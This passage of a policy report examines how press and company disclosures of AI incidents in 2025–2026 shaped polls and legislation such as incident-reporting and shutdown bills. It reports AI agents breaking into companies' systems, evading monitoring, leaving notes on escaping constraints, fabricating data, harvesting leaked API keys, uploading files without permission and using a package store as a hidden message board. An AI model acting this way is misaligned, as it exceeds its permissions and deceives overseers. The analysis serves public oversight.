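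Concern was already high before the summer. In a survey from February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reported that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in late June, up from 37% in 2021. Among people aged 30 and over, most of the rise came in the first two years.

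The disclosures may have had an effect even though the figure stayed level. Quinnipiac asked about harm in people's day-to-day lives, and an agent breaking into a software company may not have seemed relevant to respondents. Other news was also affecting opinion. In the Pew survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 64% in 2024. By the time Reuters/Ipsos finished its September poll, leaders of AI companies had called for a slowdown and an Anthropic researcher had publicly quit over the risk of human extinction.

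Attention is harder to track because pollsters asked different questions. In June, 48% of voters in a non-random sample told Narrative Strategies (2026) that they had recently seen, read or heard "a lot" about AI. In September, 69% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that they had followed the news about companies' calls for a slowdown. Attention probably rose over the summer, but these figures do not establish that.

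### The November exit poll

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll at the 3 November midterm elections said AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Because the question combined AI and data centres, the result does not distinguish voters who feared rogue agents from those who disliked the noise of a nearby data centre.

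Writers handled the ambiguity differently. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, reported the same figures, 23% "crucial" and 33% "major", as if the question had been only about data centres. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, described both subjects correctly but inferred that voters had apparently given lawmakers a mandate specifically on AI policy.

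Data centres probably account for much of the 56%. PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* reported residents' complaints about noise, property values, water and electricity bills, and cited polls showing that opposition rose from 49% to 61% during the year. Voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local contests over restrictions on data centres, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

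Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent voters' fear of losing their jobs to AI as well as anger about energy prices. If he is right, people who oppose data centres are partly opposing AI, though not necessarily because of how a model behaved in a test.

Calling an issue a major factor also does not mean that it changed a person's vote, since a voter can call half a dozen issues major. In a Marquette poll of Wisconsin voters before the election, data centres ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy. Pollsters would have to ask about AI incidents separately to find out whether they mattered.

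### Whether coverage informed people or alarmed them

If coverage of incidents informed people, we would expect them to distinguish between dangers from AI and know something about the evidence for each, rather than rate almost every danger as high and favour drastic measures, as they would if it mainly spread alarm.

Americans distinguish between different AI risks. In an ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos poll described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, which had already happened repeatedly. Only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, which is much more speculative. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents, even after a summer of stories about agents.

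Most people also want AI restrained but not banned. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that very few respondents wanted to stop AI completely. Quinnipiac found that 47% preferred to slow down, while 30% wanted to pause development of powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

The choice of headline figure can make the same public look calm or frightened. Quinnipiac reported in its headline that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. That total combines the 38% who were "very concerned" with the 35% who were only "somewhat concerned". The 38% figure is much closer to the 33% who told ABC's pollsters that the risk of extinction was high.

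These answers are evidence that coverage has not caused general panic, but much weaker evidence that it has informed anyone, because people may have ranked the dangers in the same order before July. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that about eight in ten consider it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. Someone could give that answer after reading the wiki story closely or after watching *Terminator*, which one respondent mentioned. Pollsters could test knowledge by asking, for example, whether the Gemini intrusions had caused any known damage.

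Older studies of AI news suggest that risk stories correct an imbalance. In a 2018 Reuters Institute report, J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen found that nearly 60% of British articles on AI were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. Ching-Hua Chuan, Wan-Hsiu Sunny Tsai and Su Yeon Cho found in 2019 that American newspapers had discussed AI's benefits more often than its risks over the previous decade. Both studies predate ChatGPT, so the balance may be very different now.

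### Different wordings for the Gemini intrusions

A reader may remember an incident but be wrong about its cause. In the Gemini case, for example, the main facts are mostly undisputed, but writers and the company described them in very different terms. Kerns alone used or quoted several of the descriptions below, and linked to the Wall Street Journal report, whose web address contains the word "breakout".

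| Wording | Cause it suggests | Who seems to be at fault | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Breakout" | Gemini overcame its confinement | The model, and Google for failing to contain it | The test environment was already open to the internet |
| "Hacked" | Gemini attacked other companies' systems | The model, and Google as its developer | The model was following instructions to hack a fictional target |
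| Misconfigured test, or "human error" | Irregular set up the test badly | Irregular | Gemini guessed a password and used other businesses' login details |
| "The model acted appropriately" | Nothing went wrong with the model | Nobody at Google | Gemini had broken in before it stopped |

"Breakout" is the most misleading term and would better describe the Hugging Face intrusion. "Hacked" accurately describes the act but can suggest an intention to attack real companies, so readers need the context of the test.

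The open connection and the model's behaviour both contributed to the incident. Kerns concluded that it sounded like human error because it might not have happened if Irregular had configured the test properly, but it also might not have happened if Gemini had checked more carefully whether the target it was hacking was real. The evidence supports both better supervision of contractors and safer models, but a reader who hears about only one cause would want only the remedy for that cause.

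Google's phrase is defensible as a description of the moment when Gemini recognised the mistake and stopped, but too lenient as a description of the whole episode. None of the wordings mentions that Google decided not to tell the public.

A fairer sentence would be "Gemini broke into three companies' systems during a test that a contractor had mistakenly left connected to the internet." It is longer than most headlines, but it includes both causes. The effects in the table are inferences from what the words mean, since nobody appears to have tested these wordings on readers.

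### Separating the effect of the press from that of the company

No study has separated the effect of press disclosure on public understanding from the effect of company disclosure. The polls cannot separate the two effects because companies and newsrooms disclosed several incidents within a few months of one another.

A survey experiment could separate them. Researchers would write an account of an invented incident and randomly assign participants to one of four groups:

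- The first group reads nothing about the incident.
- The second reads the account as a company announcement.
- The third reads the same facts as a newspaper investigation that the company has confirmed.
- The fourth reads the newspaper version with an added sentence saying that the company had known for seven weeks.

Everyone would then answer factual questions about an AI incident's cause and consequences, and say who was to blame and what they wanted the government to do. The group that read nothing could answer only the general questions. Researchers would repeat the questions two weeks later and then tell participants that the incident was invented. They would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups.

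Comparing the newspaper readers with people who read nothing would estimate what the press adds when a company would never have published the fact. Comparing the newspaper readers with people who read the company's announcement would estimate what the press adds when the company would have published the fact anyway. Responses to the added sentence would show how much people care about the delay itself.

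This experiment would not measure attention, because participants would have to read whatever the researchers gave them. To measure attention, pollsters could ask a new random sample the same factual questions every day for a year and compare how the answers changed after press and company disclosures. But companies choose when to announce bad news, and they may pick a busy news day. Randomising publication dates, as King and his co-authors did, would solve this problem only for stories that can safely wait, since a newsroom should not delay news of a continuing danger to improve an experiment.

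## What coverage changes in law and in government action

Polls on AI barely moved in the summer of 2026, but legislators in Washington and Sacramento proposed wider reporting duties, outside audits and powers to shut models down. Officials evidently can respond to news about AI without a measurable change in public opinion. It is harder to tell how much of their response was caused by news coverage, because several proposals were older than the stories that supposedly inspired them.

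### How a story can lead to a law

In the familiar account, a newsroom exposes a wrong, the public gets angry, and legislators act because voters press them to. David Protess and six colleagues called this the mobilisation model in *The Journalism of Outrage* (1991). They tested it on six American investigations from the 1980s by surveying the public and officials and interviewing the people involved.

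The model often failed. A Chicago television series on toxic waste hardly changed viewers' opinions, but officials acted on it. For an NBC programme on fraud in home health care, reporters and the staff of a Senate subcommittee had worked together long before the broadcast, and senators had already planned hearings to follow it. Protess and his colleagues concluded that reporters and officials often deal with each other directly. The reporter gets information and a sign that the story will have results, and the official gets publicity for a cause. Public anger may help, but they don't have to wait for it.

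News coverage can have three kinds of result. A deliberative result is more discussion, such as a hearing or an inquiry. An individual result falls on particular people or organisations, such as a dismissal or a prosecution. A substantive result changes a law, a regulation or a budget. Officials can produce a deliberative result within a day, so a fast response to a story is weak evidence that a law will follow.

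John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) suggests a third route. Kingdon interviewed people who worked on federal health and transport policy. The media came up as important in only 26% of the interviews, compared with 84% for interest groups. He argued that advocates usually have a proposal ready long before anyone wants it. When an event or an election makes a problem urgent, they have a short time to present that proposal as the answer. On this account, a news story affects when a bill passes more than what the bill contains.

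The American drug law of 1962 shows that all three can operate at once. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent more than two years on a bill, mainly about drug prices, that was losing support. In July 1962 his staff helped the Washington Post reporter Morton Mintz find the story of Frances Kelsey, the government scientist who had refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects abroad. The public reaction was enormous, and Congress passed a version of Kefauver's bill within three months.

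These accounts imply different sequences of events. If public pressure matters most, public opinion should shift before officials act. Direct dealing should leave traces of contact before publication, though both sides have reasons to keep that contact quiet. If a story helped an existing bill, the bill's text should be older than the story.

### Meta's chatbot guidelines

On 14 August 2025, Reuters published its investigation of Meta's internal rules on what its chatbots could say. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document, which ran to more than 200 pages, according to Dawn's reprint of the story, *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025). The rules allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children and to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

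The first change came before Reuters published its report on Meta's rules. Reuters sent questions early in August, and Meta then removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children, probably because it expected public anger. A Meta spokesman said that the company had always prohibited such conversations with minors but had enforced the ban inconsistently. Meta left in place other passages that Reuters had flagged.

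The next day Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, told Meta that the crime subcommittee he chaired would investigate. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), he demanded every draft of the guidelines, internal incident reports on minors, and records of who had changed the rules and when, by 19 September. He also noted that Meta had made its retractions only after the content came to light. Given the speed, Hawley's office may have known about the story in advance, but his staff could also have written the letter in a day from the Reuters report.

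Eleven days after the Reuters story, 44 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies about sexual conversations between chatbots and children. *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025), the Tennessee Attorney General's announcement of the letter, pointed to Meta's internal documents. The letter cited reporting by both Reuters and the Wall Street Journal, according to 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies*. The attorneys general might have written a similar letter without the Reuters story, because the Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual roleplay with teenagers. But the internal guidelines Reuters reported showed that Meta had permitted such behavior, which made it much harder to blame a malfunction.

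California's SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots, was introduced before the story was published. State Senator Steve Padilla introduced it in January 2025, and the state senate passed it in June. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October, two months after the story. The law requires operators to take reasonable measures against exposing minors to sexually explicit material. Mithani (2025), in *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed Or Vetoed in 2025*, connects it to a growing number of suicides, especially among teenagers, after conversations in which a chatbot did not intervene.

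Legislators also weakened SB 243 during the session, and child-safety groups withdrew their support in favour of a stricter bill, AB 1064, which Newsom vetoed. If outrage over Meta had decided the outcome, the stricter bill should have had the better chance. The story may have won SB 243 a few votes or made a veto more awkward, but the bill would probably have become law anyway.

California went further the following year. SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. By then legislators could draw on a year of lawsuits and parents' testimony as well as the Reuters story, and the timing alone doesn't show how much each influenced the law.

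Reuters therefore deserves most of the credit for Meta's deletion and Hawley's inquiry, and some for the attorneys general's letter, but it has only a weak claim to credit for the statute.

### The Tumbler Ridge warning

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. Ten days later the Wall Street Journal reported that in June 2025 OpenAI's automated monitoring had flagged the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT about gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed the account, and some wanted to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI's leaders decided that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm, which was the company's standard for a referral. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell anyone outside the company.

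OpenAI had contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the attack, so investigators knew about the account before the public did. Elected officials apparently did not know that early. The office of British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said an OpenAI representative met provincial officials the day after the attack to discuss opening a Canadian office and did not mention the account.

Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, summoned OpenAI's senior safety staff to Ottawa and met them on 24 February, four days after the story. He said afterwards that he was disappointed because they had offered no substantial new safety measures. The justice minister, Sean Fraser, warned that the government would impose changes if OpenAI did not make them.

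OpenAI wrote to Solomon on 26 February. It promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police and said that under its revised rules it would refer an account like the one it had banned. It also revealed that the attacker had opened a second account after the ban. Sam Altman spoke to Solomon and Eby in early March, and in April he published a letter of apology to the town.

The public was very angry, but the shooting itself had caused much of that anger. The story gave people another target for it, and ministers learned from the story whom to summon. They acted without waiting for a poll or a campaign, presumably because anyone could predict how Canadians would feel. This case falls between the first two accounts because officials responded directly to a story, with no known contact with the reporters beforehand, but did so because they expected public pressure.

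Some of this would probably have come out without the story. The police had the account, and in a case with eight deaths, an inquest or a lawsuit would very likely have revealed that OpenAI had banned it. The argument among employees was less likely to come out, because it happened inside the company and made OpenAI look worse than the ban did. A statement saying only that the company had banned an account for breaking its rules might even have sounded responsible. The story also allowed Solomon to negotiate within two weeks of the attack, instead of after a court case.

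In those weeks, Canada obtained a set of promises from one company under threat of a law. The threat was plausible because the government had been planning new online harms legislation since before the attack, an earlier bill having died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. The promises came much faster than a statute could have.

### The proposals of 2026

#### Bills older than the incidents

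American legislators were working on AI incident reporting well before Hugging Face detected an intruder. In September 2024, a House committee approved a bill on the subject by voice vote five days after it was introduced (Open States, *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, 2024), but the bill never became law.

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a stronger bill on 25 June 2026, three weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Under his AI Incident Reporting Act, the Department of Commerce would decide which models are capable enough to be covered, and the developers of those models would have to report dangerous activity within seven days, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Commerce would pass the most serious cases to congressional leaders within 48 hours.

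Reportable events under Moran's bill include a model's attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, access to or theft of its weights, and evidence that it can speed up the development of more powerful systems, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. None of these requires an injury. If Commerce had designated the models involved, the bill would arguably cover agents that fake activity logs and agents that swap ways around their restrictions on a German wiki. Moran wrote the bill before the summer's events were public, but it fitted them better than California's existing law did. By July it had only reached the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with no co-sponsors and no amendments, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026).

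The FRONTIER Act has more support and a similar history. It grew out of a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June. Saxena (2026) recounts in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that they divided the draft into separate bills and introduced the one on catastrophic risk on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. The deadline for reporting an incident was 15 days in the draft and is 72 hours in the bill. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, three of the bill's four triggers require no harm.

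The attack probably did not prompt the shorter deadline. The sponsors' summary, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), has the date 21 July in its file name, so they had probably settled most of the text before they heard from OpenAI. New York had also already chosen 72 hours. Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July might have prompted a late change, but there was very little time for one.

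The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, looks like a response to the attack. Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it the same week. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to take emergency action against a dangerous system. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) makes the connection in its title. Still, two days is a short time to write a bill from scratch, and shutdown powers were an old idea.

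#### The letter that OpenAI answered in part

On 10 August, Casar (2026) and 28 other members of the House, including Pat Ryan of New York, sent OpenAI 23 questions about the Hugging Face attack. At least three of the questions covered more than the attack itself. The members asked how often the models had reached the internet without authorisation, how often in the past year an internal model had acted outside its limits, and whether agents had affected other companies in similar ways. They also asked how many such events OpenAI had disclosed to a government body, the people affected or the public.

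Some of the members' questions came from news reports. The members cited Reuters for claims that someone had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests, and that an agent had left notes on how other agents could free themselves from OpenAI's constraints. Casar complained that, as of 2 September, OpenAI had not described, confirmed or denied the disconnected monitoring in any document.

After Reuters published the wiki story on 4 September, Ryan wrote on X that OpenAI had refused to answer when he and Casar asked about similar cases, Nolan reported. "Refused" is too strong, since OpenAI had replied on 31 August, although Casar called the reply insufficient because it left important questions open. Anthropic, which had received a similar letter, also failed to say how often its models had acted outside their limits, according to Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI,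 Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

The members could do little about an incomplete answer because they belonged to the House minority, which cannot issue subpoenas on its own. Four days after the answer arrived, the wiki story gave them an example of what an incomplete answer could leave out. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had campaigned on AI regulation, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the European Union, and whether this proved the need for mandatory rules. The European Commission would not say when OpenAI had reported the wiki to it, so the answer to his first question is still unknown.

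Five days after the story, Senator Richard Blumenthal also wrote to OpenAI. His letter, which his office published, shows how much an official without access to a company's records depends on other people's work. He cited the New York Times on the limits of the outside review and Time magazine for an OpenAI employee's remark that related incidents had "been happening for a while". He relied on the researchers' own website for information about the wiki and on a thread in an online forum for information about other affected sites. He presented the episode as a reason to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which he and Hawley had introduced in September 2025. Kingdon described almost exactly this behavior, in which an official uses a new problem to promote a proposal he already had.

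#### California's change of course

California is the clearest case of an old proposal returning. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, arguing that it could hold back innovation. The bill would have required the largest developers to undergo outside audits and to be able to shut their models down. A little-remembered provision would also have given developers 72 hours to tell the attorney general about certain events, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The state could have used that wording to argue for a report on the Hugging Face attack without showing that anyone was hurt.

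On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including audits, a shutdown mechanism and the reporting of "a range of loss-of-control incidents". CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as a response to growing public alarm, and mentioned attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents and a researcher's resignation from Anthropic. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, said he was glad to see his 2024 framework "still being used to guide policy in 2026."

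Newsom had suggested a special session of the legislature the day before the order. The Wall Street Journal published its story about Gemini on the same day as the order, so anyone who later drew up a timeline might read the order as a response to the story.

The old ideas had also become politically easier to support. Several of the largest developers had opposed SB 1047, but by September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for outside monitoring and a slower pace, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had said they would accept outside evaluators. Newsom was also preparing for a likely presidential campaign against the record of an administration that opposed regulation. Any of these factors might have changed his position even if the press had disclosed nothing.

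The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November and has no legal force, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Newsom released it two days later. Under its recommendations, officials could halt a model at once if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it, and the developer could then go to court. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists other recommendations, including giving companies 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident and extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. State officials might also assign auditors to companies, so that the auditors would not depend on the companies' goodwill.

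In the announcement, the governor justified these measures by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped testing environments (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed many of these incidents themselves.

#### Where the proposals stood at the start of December

None of these proposals was law when December began.

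| Proposal | Earliest version | Main change to incident reporting | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | June 2026 | Report to Commerce within 7 days | In a House committee by July |
| FRONTIER Act | Draft of 4 June 2026 | Report within 72 hours; most triggers need no harm | Trahan was rewriting it in November |
| AI Kill Switch Act | July 2026 | Mainly concerns shutdown powers | Introduced in the House |
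| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Framework of June 2026 | Report major incidents to Commerce | Private draft in early November |
| California's recommendations | SB 1047, 2024, for audits and shutdown | Report within 48 hours; more kinds of incident | Governor's office had drafted a bill |

The federal bills will lapse in early January unless Congress passes them. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on the wider package in December. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan was instead rewriting the bill to expand incident reporting and override only weaker state laws, and might go ahead without Obernolte. Baker Botts notes that Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws on incident reporting. A weak federal law could therefore leave California with fewer reports than it will soon require.

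The Democrats won the House in November, and Ryan had promised hearings if they did. From January, the party's committee chairs will be able to subpoena the records that Casar could only request. Moran co-chairs a new cross-party caucus on AI safety with George Whitesides, who signed Casar's letter. Its members plan to assess AI incidents as they happen and advise Congress on how to respond.

California could act sooner. On 23 November Newsom said his office had drafted a bill and that he wanted it passed within 30 days, Saxena reported in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. Legislators return on 7 December and Newsom leaves office on 4 January. In a regular session, the state's constitution normally bars action on a bill until 31 days after its introduction, unless three-quarters of the members of the house concerned agree to waive the wait. Newsom would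 therefore need that majority or a special session to meet his deadline. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority" if the task falls to him.

### Facts from newsrooms and facts from companies

Five cases do not show that officials acted faster on facts the press disclosed than on facts companies disclosed. We would expect that difference if officials responded mainly to having information withheld from them.

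| Fact | Who disclosed it | An early official response | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's chatbot guidelines | Reuters | Hawley opened an inquiry | 1 |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI | Lieu and Moran introduced a bill | 2 |
| OpenAI's earlier knowledge of the Tumbler Ridge attacker | The Wall Street Journal | Solomon met OpenAI's staff | 4 |
| OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki | Reuters and outside researchers | Blumenthal demanded answers | 5 |
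| Claude models broke into three organisations | Anthropic | Casar and others demanded answers | 11 |

The differences are small and depend more on the events than on who announced them. An attack by hundreds of agents, or an account belonging to a killer, would alarm any legislator. The cases also include only those in which officials responded. Many disclosures of both kinds must have produced no response, and nobody has counted them.

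When journalists reveal a fact that a company has kept to itself, officials seem to ask about the company's candour as well as its controls. After OpenAI's own disclosure, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) questioned how rigorously the company secured and monitored its testing environments. After the Meta story, Hawley asked whether the company had misled the public or regulators. After the wiki story, Blumenthal asked when OpenAI had known and why it had kept quiet.

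The distinction is not clear-cut. Casar asked about undisclosed incidents in August, when the main facts had come from companies. In September Hawley demanded OpenAI's internal communications about the Hugging Face attack and accused the company of giving the outside investigators too little, as CyberScoop reported. But he did so after the wiki story had made OpenAI's candour an issue.

For incident reporting, candour matters more than speed. When a company discloses an attack on its own initiative, its lobbyists can argue that voluntary disclosure works. That argument is weaker when a newsroom finds an incident the company did not disclose. After the wiki story, Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group Midas Project, told Nolan that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and called for wider reporting laws.

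If Reuters had never published the wiki story, Congress would still have had the FRONTIER Act and Moran's bill, and California would still have had the Hugging Face attack to respond to, which a state official had said fell below the reporting threshold. Newsom would probably still have ordered some kind of review. The most likely difference is that the case for mandatory disclosure would have been weaker, resting on suspicion until the attorney general's lawsuit in November.

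### Whether such laws fit the next case

A law passed in response to a vivid story may fit that case but not the next one. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein explain in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) that people judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily they can recall an example, so heavy coverage of one event makes similar events seem common. Activists and politicians then have reason to repeat the example, and officials spend money and attention on it that might have prevented more harm elsewhere. When Lieu asked for an emergency session in September 2026, the Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, raised a similar worry, saying "We don't need everyone to panic right now," according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026).

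A legislator who thinks only of the account that OpenAI should have reported in the Tumbler Ridge case will overlook the false reports that a reporting rule could produce across all users. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot has 10 million users in a country and ten of them are planning an attack. Its monitoring flags eight of the ten, and also flags one in a thousand of everyone else. If the company reported every flagged user, the police would receive eight useful names and about 10,000 useless ones. They might well miss the eight, and thousands of people would come under suspicion for writing fiction or venting anger. Employees can remove many false alarms before anyone calls the police, as OpenAI's staff tried to do.

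California's November report is too narrow because it covers only catastrophic risk, the subject of the summer's news, and leaves out discrimination, job losses and harm to children's mental health. Its co-authors reply that it will be easier to test models for other harms once the state has a system of qualified auditors for catastrophic risk.

Drafting a bill before a story breaks, as happened with Moran's, is a partial answer, because the bill cannot have been tailored to the story. It may still not address the problem the story revealed. Roberta Romano argued in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005) that Congress filled its response to the Enron scandal with ideas that reformers had promoted for years and that research already gave reason to doubt. The 1962 drug law also fit poorly with the news that prompted it. Thalidomide was unsafe, and the government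 could already keep unsafe drugs off the market, but the best-known new requirement was that companies prove their drugs worked. Though valuable, this reform had little to do with the birth defects in the news.

John Coffee replies in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that waiting for a calmer moment usually means getting no law. In ordinary times, companies tend to win because they pay close attention to regulation while the public does not. Only a crisis makes enough voters care, and only briefly, so he argues that legislators should pass an imperfect law while they can and correct it afterwards. SB 1047 partly supports his argument. Its audits and shutdown requirement failed in an ordinary year against industry opposition, then returned within two months of the Hugging Face attack.

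How much harm a poorly designed law causes depends on what the law does. If legislators define reportable incidents badly, companies will file some pointless reports and omit some important ones, but the reports will help officials see what to fix. Moran's bill would also let Commerce set the thresholds, so Congress would not have to pass a new law each time models changed. A misdirected shutdown order or police referral immediately harms a business or a person. Legislators therefore have much better reason to expand reporting quickly after a story than to create shutdown or referral powers quickly.

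## How press disclosure and formal incident reporting affect each other

Most of the proposals to widen incident reporting would send reports to government offices, not to the public. Reporters would still be looking for many of the same facts, and their stories can change what companies tell officials. There are four ways this can happen:

- A story prompts a report, because the company expects officials to ask about what they have just read.
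- A story exposes a missing report, by showing that a company knew something and had not told officials.
- A story publishes what a confidential report contains.
- The prospect of a story discourages candid reporting, because people write less down if they expect to see it in a newspaper.

The Tumbler Ridge case is a fairly clear example of press coverage prompting a company to report, because OpenAI told the Canadian government about the attacker's second account only after the Wall Street Journal had reported on the first. Google says it had already notified federal authorities when the Journal published its Gemini story. If so, the story cannot have prompted the notice.

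The New York Times revealed in 2024 that OpenAI's executives had not told the FBI about the hacker in the company's messaging systems. The law may well not have required them to report it.

No newsroom is known to have published a leaked incident report filed under an AI law, but something similar has happened in banking. In September 2020 BuzzFeed News and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the FinCEN Files, based on more than 2,100 confidential reports that banks had sent the US Treasury about suspicious transactions. The stories embarrassed both the banks, which had kept moving money for clients they had flagged, and the government, which had often done little about the warnings it received. The Treasury official who leaked the reports went to prison for six months.

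Whether publicity discourages candour is the most disputed of the four, and much of the case for confidential reporting depends on it.

### The wiki report in Brussels

Nolan reported that on 7 September 2026, three days after the Reuters story about the German wiki, the European Commission confirmed that it had an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when the report arrived.

Without that date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met its deadline. They would also need to know the type of incident and when OpenAI became aware of it, since the deadlines in the EU's code of practice run from then. The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI had signed the code, but that a wiki full of agents' messages does not fit neatly into the categories of security breaches or serious harm. The table shows how much these facts matter. Its second row assumes, for illustration, that OpenAI became aware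 two weeks before the story.

| When OpenAI became aware | Deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach (5 days) | Deadline for other serious harm (15 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 21 June, when someone on its network first visited the wiki | 26 June | 6 July |
| 21 August | 26 August | 5 September |

A report filed on 1 September would have been about two months late under either reading of the first row. Under the second row, it would have been six days late on the stricter reading and four days early on the other. There may also have been no deadline, if the episode was not a serious incident under the Act and OpenAI filed voluntarily.

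Without that date, it is also unclear whether the Reuters story prompted the report or drew attention to one that was already overdue, as it would have been if OpenAI had known since June and filed in late August. The Commission could settle much of this by publishing the date, which would reveal nothing about OpenAI's technology.

### OpenAI's disclosure scheme

The story had a clearer effect on what OpenAI told the public. When OpenAI acknowledged the episode, it also promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE. It announced one on 16 September, 12 days after the story.

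The scheme applies when, for example, a model does something nobody authorised, evades oversight, or starts working with other models unprompted. A case can qualify even if it harmed nobody and fits no wider pattern, and it can arise at any point from development to deployment, according to an AFP report in Khaleej Times, *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026). On paper, this is far broader than California's law, which mostly requires an incident to involve death or injury.

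In *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, Fried and Sabin (2026) reported that any employee can flag a case under the scheme, and that the safety and alignment teams then review it and put it on one of three tracks. OpenAI promises to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Cases that need a larger investigation, generally complex ones involving third parties, take longer. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends.

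It published six incidents along with the scheme:

- An unreleased model in the Astra family put instructions to ignore its developer's messages into its own context summaries, the notes that a model writes to itself so that it can continue a long task. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.
- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol models aimed to conceal mistakes, invent missing historical data and hide mismatches between versions of a source.
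- A model searched GitHub for API keys (codes that give software access to an online service) that other people had exposed by accident. It also tried to use disposable email accounts, and then made up the earnings data it had failed to find.
- On two occasions, in October and January, models uploaded material to public file-hosting services without asking the user, to obtain citations or image-search results.
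- Models used an internal store for software packages as a message board, where they exchanged requests and answers between training tasks that were supposed to be separate.
- Agents working together uploaded a workbook to public hosting services so that other agents could fetch it, although their instructions allowed only local files.

None of the six had significant consequences. The message board is the most informative for outsiders, because it shows the same behaviour as on the German wiki, but in a place where no volunteer could have found it. Without OpenAI's account, a reporter would have needed a source inside the company to learn about it.

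The earliest incident was in October 2025, about 11 months before OpenAI published it. The new time limits might not have shortened that gap, since they presumably start when an employee flags a case or the teams sort it, rather than when the model misbehaves.

OpenAI also controls most of the important decisions. Its teams decide whether an event counts and how much investigation it needs. The company can delay disclosing details because of security, legal and "responsible-disclosure" obligations. Employees overruled by colleagues can appeal to senior leadership, but the New York Times reported that top executives had overruled the two employees who warned about test monitoring. No outsider checks the list of flagged cases, and OpenAI faces no penalty under the scheme for missing its own deadlines.

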